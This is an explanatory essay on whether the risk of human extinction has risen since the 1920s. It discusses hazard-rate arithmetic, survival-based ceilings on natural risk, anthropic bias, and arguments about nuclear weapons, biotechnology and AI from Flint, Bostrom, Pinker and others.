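# Has the risk of human extinction increased over the last century?

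## Extinction, collapse and how their yearly risk is measured

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Until the twentieth century, only natural hazards, such as a large asteroid or a supervolcano, could plausibly have caused it. Since then, people have built nuclear weapons, learned to alter pathogens and begun to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Many writers conclude that anthropogenic risk, the risk from hazards people create, has made extinction more likely than it was a hundred years ago. Others answer that wealth, science and institutions have made the species safer, or that the data cannot settle the question. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the word "risk" for different quantities.

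Civilisational collapse is a large and lasting worldwide loss of population, institutions and technical capacity, from which any survivors may or may not recover. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced the concept of existential catastrophe in 2002, and *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* compares his definition from that year with his 2012 revision. Both versions refer to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than human beings, so, read literally, they might not cover human extinction if intelligent machines survived and flourished. Extinction is sharply defined, but it is unclear how much potential must be lost for any other outcome to qualify as an existential catastrophe.

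One of these risks can rise while another falls or stays the same. A world government with total surveillance might make nuclear war almost impossible, which would lower the risk of extinction, but make permanent tyranny much more likely. A well-stocked refuge on a remote island would lower the risk of extinction without changing the risk of collapse. Dependence on a few power grids and shipping routes may make the economy easier to bring down than it was in the 1920s without making humanity much easier to exterminate.

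### How the question arose

For a long time few people thought of extinction as something that could happen in the ordinary course of nature. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, give several reasons. Scientists largely doubted that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier identified the bones of mammoths and mastodons. Before Darwin, most people set humans apart from nature and took their account of how the world would end from religion. Until after 1950, the only mechanism scientists agreed could kill everyone was the slow running-down of the universe. After the First World War, people feared mostly for civilisation, but Winston Churchill (1924), in *Shall we all commit suicide?*, raised the possibility that the human race could be exterminated. He speculated about a bomb the size of an orange with some secret power,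 about pilotless aircraft, and about chemical and biological weapons, and he looked to the League of Nations for an answer. Freeman (2010), in *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question*, quotes the historian Martin Gilbert's judgement that the essay made more impact than anything else Churchill wrote in those years.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell began writing *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) three days after the destruction of Hiroshima. He warned that "either we shall all perish" or people would have to acquire some common sense, but the future he described was a collapse with survivors. A war with atomic bombs on both sides would destroy the large cities, laboratories and centres of government, leaving small farming communities that presumably could not build another bomb. He wanted an international authority to hold all uranium and have the sole power to make bombs, but he expected neither Washington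 nor Moscow to agree. By December 1954, the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear weapons, and Russell's outline for a broadcast, printed in *Man's Peril, 1954–55*, set aside the question of who should dominate and asked "should there be any human beings". In July 1955, the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) warned of "universal death" from radioactive fallout, which would kill a minority suddenly and the majority slowly.

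In *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in June 1955, John von Neumann argued that the world had become "undersized and underorganized" for its technology. He was a mathematician who had worked on American nuclear weapons and then sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. He looked twenty-five years ahead because, as The Free Press recounts, *Fortune* magazine had asked a group of prominent figures to imagine America in 1980. He argued that the industrial revolution had made energy, control and communication cheaper and faster. Human reaction times and habits had not changed, so people used the extra speed to act over larger areas rather than to finish the same tasks sooner. Expanding into new territory and joining larger political units had relieved the tensions that technology created, but by the middle of the century that room was running out, because the earth is finite. In 1940 even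 the larger countries of continental western Europe could not take a major military defeat without collapsing, and von Neumann expected nuclear weapons to put every nation in that position. He traced some phases of the crisis back to 1914 and regarded the bomb as its climax.

He did not believe that banning particular inventions would help. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together, and that official secrecy can keep them apart for only perhaps five years. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and no authority could provide that until nations had settled their conflicts. He thought abolishing war would be better, but doubted that revulsion against it would outlast the memory of 1939–45. He was left with "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and the hope that humanity, having come through similar tests, would come through this one.

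The essay is limited evidence about extinction. Von Neumann gave no probability and thought it presumptuous to say whether war would come before 1980, so the absence of such a war by then hardly counts against him. For the same reason, later dangers should not count as a successful prediction. He gave a reason to expect danger to grow, which depends on how three capacities develop relative to one another, but he did not estimate how much it would grow.

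Those capacities are power, coordination and control. Power is the ability to change the world, including the ability to wreck it. Coordination is the ability of states, companies and people to agree on a course and keep to it when each could gain by breaking the agreement. Control over a technology is the ability to decide whether people build and use it, how fast and for what purpose, and to stop it. In August 1945 the United States controlled the atomic bomb with almost no coordination, because nobody else could make one. Russell considered the possibility that Americans might use their lead to force disarmament on everyone else, even if that meant one or two short wars. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, ended the monopoly, and from then on nobody could control the world's bombs without some coordination.

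Coordination can also exist without control. Governments might all sign and honour a ban, yet still be unable to stop a small group from building what it forbids in private. More treaties and fewer wars are therefore only indirect evidence about control. Control over a single AI system also differs from control of AI development, which is people's capacity to set the pace, direction and limits of AI building. A company could own a perfectly obedient system and have little say over how fast it and its rivals build the next one.

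### From a yearly rate to a century's risk

The standard measure is the hazard rate: the probability that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. To get from yearly rates to the risk over a longer period, multiply the chances of surviving each year and subtract the result from one. If the rates in successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₙ, then

risk over n years = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

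If the risk of extinction is a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving any one year is 0.999. The chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.999^100, or about 0.905, so the risk over the century is about 9.5%. Adding the yearly risks would give 10%, which is slightly too high because extinction can happen only once. This error is negligible at low rates but grows as the rate rises. At 1% a year, the risk over the century is about 63%, while addition would give 100%.

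A single figure for a century's extinction risk doesn't show whether the yearly risk rose or fell. If the yearly risk is 0.01% for fifty years and 0.19% for the next fifty, the century's risk is about 9.5%, the same as with a constant 0.1%, even though the yearly risk has grown nineteenfold. Determining whether extinction has become more likely therefore requires knowing how the yearly risk changed over time. Cumulative risk, the chance that extinction will have happened by a given date, doesn't show this either, because it keeps rising even if each year is safer than the last.

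### Risks that accrue and risks of passage

A yearly rate suits state risks, which accrue for as long as a situation lasts, better than transition risks, which come from passing once through a change. The EA Forum's *State vs step risk*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, calls the second kind "step risk" and names AI as perhaps the clearest example. Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. As the entry points out, unless people learn to deflect them, a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it can happen.

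A yearly rate can be misleading for transition risks. Suppose the transition to a new technology carries a 5% total risk of extinction, whatever its speed. That is about 0.5% a year over ten years, or about 0.26% a year over twenty. The slower transition looks half as dangerous each year, but the total risk is the same. Delay helps if people use the extra time to reduce the 5%, but it adds risk if some state risk continues in the meantime. According to the EA Forum entry, there is therefore no general presumption for or against postponing a transition. Andy Fitch, interviewing the philosopher Toby Ord, described the practical difference as a need to meet state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible.

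The EA Forum entry also associates natural risks with states and anthropogenic risks with transitions, and infers that most of the total risk comes from entering new states. This inference seems hasty, because nuclear arsenals are human-made, yet the danger from them accumulates each year, much as it does with asteroids. A large share of the total risk could therefore be anthropogenic even if state risk is also large.

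It also helps to divide a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as disaster researchers commonly do. The hazard is the source of harm, for example a nuclear war that fills the upper atmosphere with smoke. (A "hazard rate" is something different, the yearly probability of the final outcome.) Exposure is how many people the harm reaches, and vulnerability is how likely those people are to die of it. To cause extinction, the harm has to reach everyone, including islanders, submarine crews and people with years of stored food, and leave none of them able to carry on.

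The risks of collapse and extinction can move in opposite directions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the chance of a large nuclear war is 1% a year, and such a war would have a 30% chance of causing collapse and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. The yearly risk is then 0.3% for collapse and 0.001% for extinction, or roughly 26% and 0.1% over a century. Now suppose that deadlier arsenals frighten governments into caution. War becomes half as likely, but ten times as likely to kill everyone if it happens, while its chance of causing collapse stays the same. The yearly risk of collapse falls by half, to 0.15%, but the risk of extinction rises fivefold, to 0.005%. A historian who counted wars and an analyst who studied weapons effects could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the trend from accurate facts.

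### Which years, and whose risk

A comparison across the century can use three dates. The 1920s are a natural starting point, because industrial war and poison gas existed by then but nuclear weapons did not. The second is the years just after 1945, when atomic bombs existed in small numbers and, until 1949, in only one country. The third is 2026, with large nuclear arsenals, engineered biology and rapidly advancing AI. Claims about the near term usually cover the ten to thirty years after that. Three dates can miss a peak that falls between them. For example, extinction could be more likely in 2026 than in 1926 but less likely than it was at the height of the Cold War.

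"The risk in 1945" has at least three meanings. One is the chance that humanity would die out during that year. Apart from natural hazards, that chance was close to zero, because the United States had only a handful of nuclear bombs and no other country had any.

The risk in 1945 can also mean the later danger that actions that year made possible. By this measure it was very high, because hydrogen bombs followed within a decade. The risk was also high in the winter of 1938–39, when physicists identified nuclear fission, although fission threatened nobody at the time. This measure captures something important, but it has two problems. It requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and another laboratory would probably have discovered fission if Otto Hahn's had not. The results also can't be added up across years, because a single nuclear war in 1983 would be counted in 1938,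 1945 and every other year that helped make it possible.

Finally, the phrase can mean what informed people at the time should have believed. Russell reported a fear among the bomb's makers that it might destroy "the whole planet". Beard and Torres describe an early worry that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which scientists quickly dismissed. Ignition was always physically impossible, so the actual chance was zero. But before anyone had done the calculation, a careful person would have had good reason to put the chance above zero.

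The evidence divides in the same way. Humanity's long survival is evidence about the chance of extinction in a given year, mostly from natural causes, and implies that the natural risk is at most small. The history of weapons and laboratories is more informative about dangers that arise in one year and persist into later ones. Expert surveys and the Doomsday Clock record beliefs about the danger, which can change a lot even when the danger doesn't. For example, hardly anyone worried about asteroid impacts in the 1920s. Concern has grown because scientists have since linked an impact to the extinction of the dinosaurs, but the chance of an asteroid hitting the earth has not increased.

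## What humanity's long survival shows about natural risk

Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. For nearly all of that time, they had no technology that could wipe out the species or protect it from an asteroid. If natural causes had a good chance of killing everyone in a typical century, it would be very surprising that humans had survived 2,000 centuries. Their survival therefore puts an upper limit on natural risk, which serves as a baseline for judging how much risk people have added since 1945.

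### From years survived to a ceiling on risk

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated an upper limit on the natural extinction rate. They assumed that this rate, μ, is constant, which fits the fossil record of many other groups of species fairly well. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt), where e is about 2.718. This is the continuous version of multiplying together the chances of surviving each year, and when μ is small, it almost equals the yearly probability of extinction.

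If the natural extinction rate were one in 10,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about one in 500 million. At one in a million a year, it would be e^(−0.2), or about 82%. Humanity's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against the higher rate but almost no evidence against the lower one. To find how high a rate must be for survival to count against it, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divided the chance of survival at each rate by the chance at a baseline of one in 100 million a year, where survival is nearly certain. They called this ratio the relative likelihood. The table gives the yearly rates at which it falls to a tenth and to a millionth, for four ways of dating the start of the record.

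| Start of the record | Years survived | Relative likelihood of 1 in 10 | Relative likelihood of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

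A yearly risk of one in 87,000 is about 0.11% per century, or one in 870. A yearly risk of one in 14,000 is about 0.7% per century, and one in 870,000 is about 0.011%.

These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far below any of them. The one in ten is roughly the chance that a species would last as long as ours has if its extinction risk were one in 87,000 a year. It is not the chance that the real rate is higher than that. To estimate how probable a given rate is, we also need a prior view of which rates are plausible, and someone who started out convinced that nature was very deadly could remain fairly convinced.

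The calculation assumes a constant rate of risk, but if the rate varied, the same calculation would still give an upper bound on its average over the whole period. That average could be low even if the risk was high for a few centuries.

I would trust the two-million-year figure less than the others.

The survival record of *Homo* is that of a genus, which survives as long as one of its species does. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* both died out while the genus continued. Only one human species is left, so its extinction would now end the genus.

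### Whether survivors could have found anything else

Only a species that has survived can examine its own record, which creates a bias called an observation selection effect. If a species needs a very long time to develop the language and science to date its own fossils, then every species that does this calculation will find a long record of survival, even if most such species die out early.

To measure it, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added another chance event to their model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past. They then asked how likely a 200,000-year record would be, given that this moment came before extinction. They tried four accounts of its timing:

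- a single lucky step with the same chance every year, such as a mutation that made complex language possible;
- a single step that becomes more likely over time, perhaps because populations grow;
- several steps that must happen in order;
- a fixed delay, with no luck involved.

If there is a single step with a constant chance of occurring, the bias is largest when that step is extremely slow. The relative likelihood then becomes (1 + μt)e^(−μt). This raises the one-in-ten ceiling from one in 87,000 a year to about one in 51,000, and the one-in-a-million ceiling only from one in 14,000 to one in 12,000.

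The bias stays this small because species with high extinction rates rarely survive long enough to produce scientists late in their history. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years and would need a million years, on average, to produce scientists. Almost every such species dies out first. The few that succeed do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would be very unlikely to find a 200,000-year history behind them.

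If scientists can appear only after a fixed delay of exactly τ years, they cannot appear early, so only the years after τ count as evidence and the relative likelihood is e^(−μ(t−τ)). With a delay of 195,000 years, only 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record count, and an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year would have a relative likelihood of about 61%. The models with several steps or a rising chance behave in much the same way only if their timing is extremely rigid. For a 200,000-year record to be typical at an extinction rate of one in 14,000 a year, the multi-step model needs about sixteen steps, which gives observers less than a 0.02% chance of appearing in the first 100,000 years.

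Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such confidence unreasonable. They point out that some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This evidence is indirect, because making art is very different from developing radiometric dating, but it suggests that human development followed no fixed timetable.

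### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) had made a more pessimistic argument about the same bias. The title refers to the part of the past that nobody can observe because the events in it would have prevented observers from existing. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already applied the idea to the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, arguing that only an impactor within a narrow range of sizes would have led to human beings.

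The 2010 paper gives the example of a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. In half of all possible histories there is no eruption, and in another 5% there is one and humanity survives it. Only one in eleven of the histories with survivors therefore includes an eruption, although the true chance was one in two, so the survivors' records understate the danger by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in historical records as a guide to events that nobody could survive.

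They expected the bias to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, supernovae and giant solar flares, but less so where the evidence comes from beyond the earth. Astronomers can count supernovae in other galaxies, for example, whether or not one has ever sterilised a planet. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used such evidence to estimate the rate of events that would destroy the earth. If these events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the earth formed rather late. Tegmark and Bostrom put the rate below one in a billion years. Their estimate does not cover events that would kill all humans but leave other species alive, as an eruption might.

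Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bias disappears once survivors count all their evidence. Suppose, for example, that humanity has lived through eleven periods with one eruption, and that each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone. Two hypotheses can then be compared, one in which the chance of an eruption per period is one in two, and another in which it is one in eleven.

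Given that people survived, a record with only one eruption is about four times as likely on the one-in-two hypothesis, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues described. But survival itself is about 280 times as likely on the one-in-eleven hypothesis. Combining the two ratios gives odds of about 70 to 1 in favour of one in eleven, exactly the same as if eruptions were harmless. Once the number of eruptions is known, the chance that none of them was fatal is the same on both hypotheses, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

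Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the earth from safety. Unlike a human, she could have seen humanity die out, but both have the same information about eruptions and should draw the same conclusion. He makes the same reply to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, arguing that by assuming observers appeared before extinction, they discard the evidence that humanity lasted long enough to produce them. On his analysis, the original ceilings need no correction, even with a fixed delay. *Anthropically Blind*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, likewise defends ordinary updating on one's own survival.

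Thomas's argument depends on a disputed question about how people should reason from the fact that they exist at all, and he expects some readers to reject his answer. I

f they do, the damage is limited, because the single-step model moves the ceiling by less than a factor of two. Only somebody who both rejects his argument and believes in a nearly fixed timetable for human development has reason to discard the survival record.

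Extinction rates for other species provide a check that avoids the dispute, since people would still have been around to count those extinctions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a high estimate for mammals of 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a one in 560,000 chance per species each year. The median hominin species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, depending on the correction for gaps in the fossil record. Our own ancestors probably drove some of those species to extinction, so even this record doesn't reflect natural risk alone. All these figures imply annual extinction risks below one in 87,000.

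Very large volcanic eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, by one estimate, but most of them cannot have come close to killing everyone. The largest eruption of the last two million years, at Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, once seemed to have nearly wiped out humanity, but archaeologists have since found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

### The same calculation since 1945

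Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. With t = 81, the same formula gives a one-in-ten ceiling of about 2.8% a year. A risk that high would make extinction about 94% likely within a century, yet our survival since 1945 is only weak evidence against it. At the level of near certainty used for the natural-risk ceiling of one in 14,000, the ceiling is about 16% a year.

The record is even less useful for detecting a moderate rise. Suppose the total risk had jumped in 1945 from one in 87,000 a year to one in 1,000, an 87-fold increase. Humanity would still have had a 92% chance of surviving to 2026, compared with 99.9% without the jump, so the fact that people are still here can't show whether the jump happened.

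*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) describes a formula engineers use to estimate the yearly chance of failure for something that has never failed. After n years, the estimate is 1/(3n). At that rate, there would be about a 72% chance of going n years without a failure. The formula gives one in 600,000 for humanity's 200,000 years, about 0.4% for the 77 years between 1945 and the paper, and 0.41% for 81 years. By this measure, nuclear weapons appear to be thousands of times more dangerous than all natural hazards combined.

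But the formula uses no information about nuclear weapons beyond the 81 years humanity has survived them. It would give a new kind of pen that went on sale in 1945 the same 0.41% yearly risk of exterminating humanity, or about 34% a century. The natural figure is lower only because humanity has survived natural risks for 200,000 years rather than 81. A short record doesn't rule out a high risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is high.

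Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore needed other grounds for their view that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. They took President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even, and assumed that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction. That gives at least a one in 3,000 chance of extinction in 1962, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on natural risk. The result depends heavily on the assumption. If only one nuclear war in 10,000 would cause extinction, the figure drops below that limit, though it stays well above one in 870,000.

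### Old hazards in a new world

The ceilings on natural risk apply to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Baum accepts that natural hazards have probably changed little over human history, but people have changed a great deal. He argues that 200,000 years of survival is little evidence of how modern civilisation would cope. Solar storms are his clearest example. A storm as strong as the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 arrives perhaps once in 100 to 500 years. It would have done no harm for most of human history, but now it could cut off electricity and damage satellites.

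Much of this objection concerns collapse through dependence on global supply networks. Baum's argument about extinction relies on a few narrower scenarios. A future population with no subsistence farmers might be unable to feed itself after a disaster that earlier people would have survived. An exploding meteor might be mistaken for a missile attack and set off a nuclear war. Baum counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space prompted some kind of military reaction.

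Disease is the most serious of these routes. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argues that the chance of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than earlier analyses suggested. Those analyses inferred that such pandemics must be rare because almost none had occurred. Manheim replies that the historical data suffer from selection biases and that the underlying risk changes over time. Baum explains that a pathogen that killed an entire isolated band 50,000 years ago would have stopped there, perhaps leaving no trace for archaeologists, whereas today it could travel by air to every large city.

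This argument removes a reason for confidence but doesn't show that the risk is high. Doctors and public health agencies can also do far more against an epidemic than foragers could. The ceilings are still useful because, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out, anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural disease at one in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the most optimistic ceiling. Nearly all of that risk would then be due to how people live now. If Baum and Manheim are right, their argument weakens the claim that "natural" hazards are negligible but strengthens the case that extinction has become more likely over the last century.

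### Whether natural risk has fallen

In 1926 nobody could have predicted an asteroid impact or done anything about it. According to Baum, astronomers have now found more than 90% of the large asteroids that come near the Earth, and none of those found is on course to hit it. Asteroids at least a kilometre wide hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or a chance of about one in 5,000 per century on average. Taking the surveys into account, Toby Ord put the chance for the coming century at about one in 120,000.

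Most of that 24-fold drop comes from better knowledge. The asteroids that astronomers have tracked and cleared were going to miss Earth anyway. The physical danger falls only if people can find an object on a collision course and move it. NASA took a first step in September 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. An asteroid five kilometres wide would have roughly 30,000 times the mass, so deflecting one would take a much harder push or much earlier warning.

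People have made less progress against other natural hazards. Nobody can stop a supervolcano or shield the earth from a nearby exploding star. Baum notes that greenhouse gas emissions have probably postponed the next ice age by at least 30,000 years, but an ice age was not a danger for this century anyway.

Even a perfect asteroid defence would reduce the total risk of extinction only slightly. Objects five kilometres or more across, the size that might threaten everyone, hit Earth about once every six million years. If nuclear war added even 0.001 percentage points to the annual risk of extinction, that would be sixty times the risk the defence could remove.

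## The argument that power has grown faster than coordination

The record of survival since 1945 is too short to show whether the total risk of extinction rose that year. Many writers therefore argue from the causes of the risk instead. Like von Neumann, they think people have become far better at destroying things without becoming much better at agreeing not to destroy them.

### Flint's argument and the charge of circularity

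The independent researcher Alex Flint gave a deliberately spare version of the argument in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021). He wanted a reason to worry about AI that would hold whether AI systems turn out to be agents or tools, one system or many. His subject is existential risk, which is broader than extinction. The argument has five steps:

1. Over the past few thousand years, people have gained a great deal of power over the future of life on earth.
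2. Existential risk is much higher now than it was then, because of that growth in power.
3. By default, then, a quick gain in power will raise existential risk further.
4. AI is more likely than anything else under way to give people a quick gain in power.
5. By default, then, developing AI will raise existential risk.

Flint leaves AI out of the second step because including it would assume what he wants to prove. That step has to rely on other threats, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

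The fourth step starts from the observation that powerful institutions need people to run them. A court needs judges and clerks, and even Google's search engine would stop working without the people who maintain its data centres and power supply. Every powerful system therefore includes human minds, which nobody can improve by trial and error as engineers improve aeroplanes. If AI systems gain influence without needing people to run them, people could improve every part of them, so Flint expects their power to grow over years or decades. His argument doesn't require people to lose control to machines, because he thinks sudden power is dangerous enough in human hands. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly acquires vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world.

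The qualification "by default" matters because Flint accepts that some rapid gains in power have lowered existential risk, and that skilful AI development could too. His claim is about the overall trend of the past ten thousand years.

A reader commenting on the essay called the argument circular. The reader said that no technology posed an existential risk until 1945, so humanity's power grew for thousands of years without any such danger. Michael Faraday's nineteenth-century research, the reader argued, looks dangerous only as an early step towards dangerous AI, and only to people who already fear AI. Flint answered that nobody can have an existential catastrophe in their past, so the lack of one doesn't settle the matter. In his view, a badly coordinated humanity adds to the risk when it develops bioweapons or their precursors, and the same reasoning applies to still earlier technologies.

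The two were using "risk" in different senses. If it means the chance of humanity dying out in a given year, the reader is right, because that chance stayed close to the natural level from the invention of farming until the 1940s, even as human power grew many times over. Flint's ten-thousand-year trend is then nearly flat until the 1940s and rises only after that.

Flint's argument is stronger if the risk in a given year includes the later dangers that developments that year made possible, and it doesn't need AI as an example. Faraday's discoveries led to the electromagnets that separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and also to the refrigerators that keep vaccines cold. In this sense, every danger that people create depends on earlier human achievements, however quickly those came. This makes the second step almost impossible to refute, but it doesn't support the third, which is about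 speed.

The phrase can also mean what informed people should have believed at the time. In 1925 they had little more to go on than Churchill's speculations. Judging by precedent, they would have concluded that new inventions don't threaten the species, yet hydrogen bombs existed thirty years later. So the reader's history is no better a guide than Flint's, because a long run of harmless inventions is weak evidence about a new kind of invention.

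That leaves Flint with a few cases since 1945. They fit a threshold better than a steady rise, because folly could kill everyone only above a certain level of destructive capacity.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can un-invent a technology once it has been drawn. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

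Bostrom's main example is a version of history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's version, a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass are enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have struggled to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If nuclear physics were banned, physicists would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the secret anyway. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, after the first few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with informers, police raids and summary executions.

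The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns;
- the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake;
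- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. In Type-1, individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, as they could if nuclear weapons were easy to make. In Type-2a, powerful states can devastate civilisation and have a reason to do it, for example because whoever strikes first would win. In Type-2b, many people each gain by doing a little damage, and the total is ruinous, as it would be with a much worse form of global warming. Type-0 is a technology with a hidden danger that its inventors set off by accident. The first atomic test would have been an example if the early fear that it would ignite the atmosphere had been correct.

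These dangers need different defences. Better policing might stop a terrorist with an easily made bomb, but it would do nothing about two states that each fear the other will strike first. A treaty might restrain those states but fail to stop the terrorist. Neither policing nor a treaty helps against a hidden danger unless somebody checks for it before the first test.

Ladish, in *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same urn analogy. He points out that fear of a rival has repeatedly driven states to build dangerous weapons. American physicists built the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would, and Soviet leaders built up biological weapons because they feared the United States had them. When many inventors decide separately, those who most underestimate the danger will go ahead. Ladish accepts that coordination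 wouldn't be enough on its own, since people might draw a black ball without recognising it.

Drawing from Bostrom's urn of possible inventions risks extinction only if the urn contains a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilization that invents it, and if that devastation would kill everyone. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. His hypothesis that the world is vulnerable doesn't require the ball to kill everyone, because he counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Losing 15% of people today would leave about seven billion survivors. The world could therefore be vulnerable in his sense while extinction remained very unlikely.

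In the urn model, the yearly risk depends on how many balls people draw each year and what share of them are black. Inventors work faster than they did in the 1920s, so a constant share of black balls would mean a rising yearly risk. Nobody knows the share, though, and it could be zero. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance, according to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*.

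That warning matters because Bostrom's general remedy is drastic. He suggests some limited measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. But protecting against every Type-1 invention would require much stronger global governance and real-time surveillance of everyone, in some cases before the invention appears. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could also serve a totalitarian government, and nobody knows whether it would increase the risk of permanent tyranny more than it reduced the risk of extinction.

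Ord describes the gap as one between power and wisdom, quoting the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that people "have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Thorstad (2022) complains in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that neither says much about what becoming wise would involve. The capacities that Bostrom says are missing are easier to check. For example, one can ask whether a state can intercept a terrorist or whether rivals keep a treaty.

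Both versions compare the growth of power with the growth of coordination. Growth in prices and wages can be compared because both are measured in dollars, but power and coordination have no common unit. Risk could fall even if destructive power grew a hundredfold and coordination only doubled, as long as that doubling was enough to prevent a war. Coordination has grown to some extent, since treaties are part of the reason that none of the nine states with nuclear weapons today has used one in war since Nagasaki.

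### Whether wealth and knowledge protect people

The psychologist Steven Pinker takes the opposite view in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues that people have become richer, healthier and less likely to die violently because they applied reason and science to their problems, and that they can deal with new dangers in the same way. Earlier generations were helpless against asteroids and plagues, so in that respect technology has made the present unusually safe. Pinker also doubts that a lone fanatic could destroy civilisation. He argues that more powerful weapons take more people to build, and that large groups are easier to detect and restrain.

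The last point is the main disagreement with Bostrom about Type-1 dangers, and it may be growing less true in biology. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the main obstacle to biological weapons was the difficulty of the research rather than a shortage of materials. Clancy expects AI to lower that barrier, though he is unsure how far anyone could get without practical laboratory skill.

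Émile Torres, who co-wrote the history of existential risk research discussed earlier, accused Pinker of quoting sources out of context and misrepresenting the research. Even if all these charges were fair, they wouldn't show that risk has risen.

A bigger problem is that Pinker's best evidence concerns ordinary years. We can learn little from falling death rates about the risk of a rare event that would kill everyone. Protection from nature can only remove natural risk, which was small to begin with. So Pinker has to show that people keep their own inventions under control, and long lives and falling poverty are only indirect evidence of that.

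### What the growth models assume and derive

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a model in which the yearly risk of existential catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Total risk then depends on how dangerous each level is and how long people spend at it, so faster progress lowers total risk by shortening the time at each level. If progress stopped altogether, yearly risk would stay constant, and any constant risk above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that yearly risk may have been much lower in 1924 than it is today. But a world repeatedly sent back to 1924 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs each time, and one of them would presumably end in catastrophe eventually.

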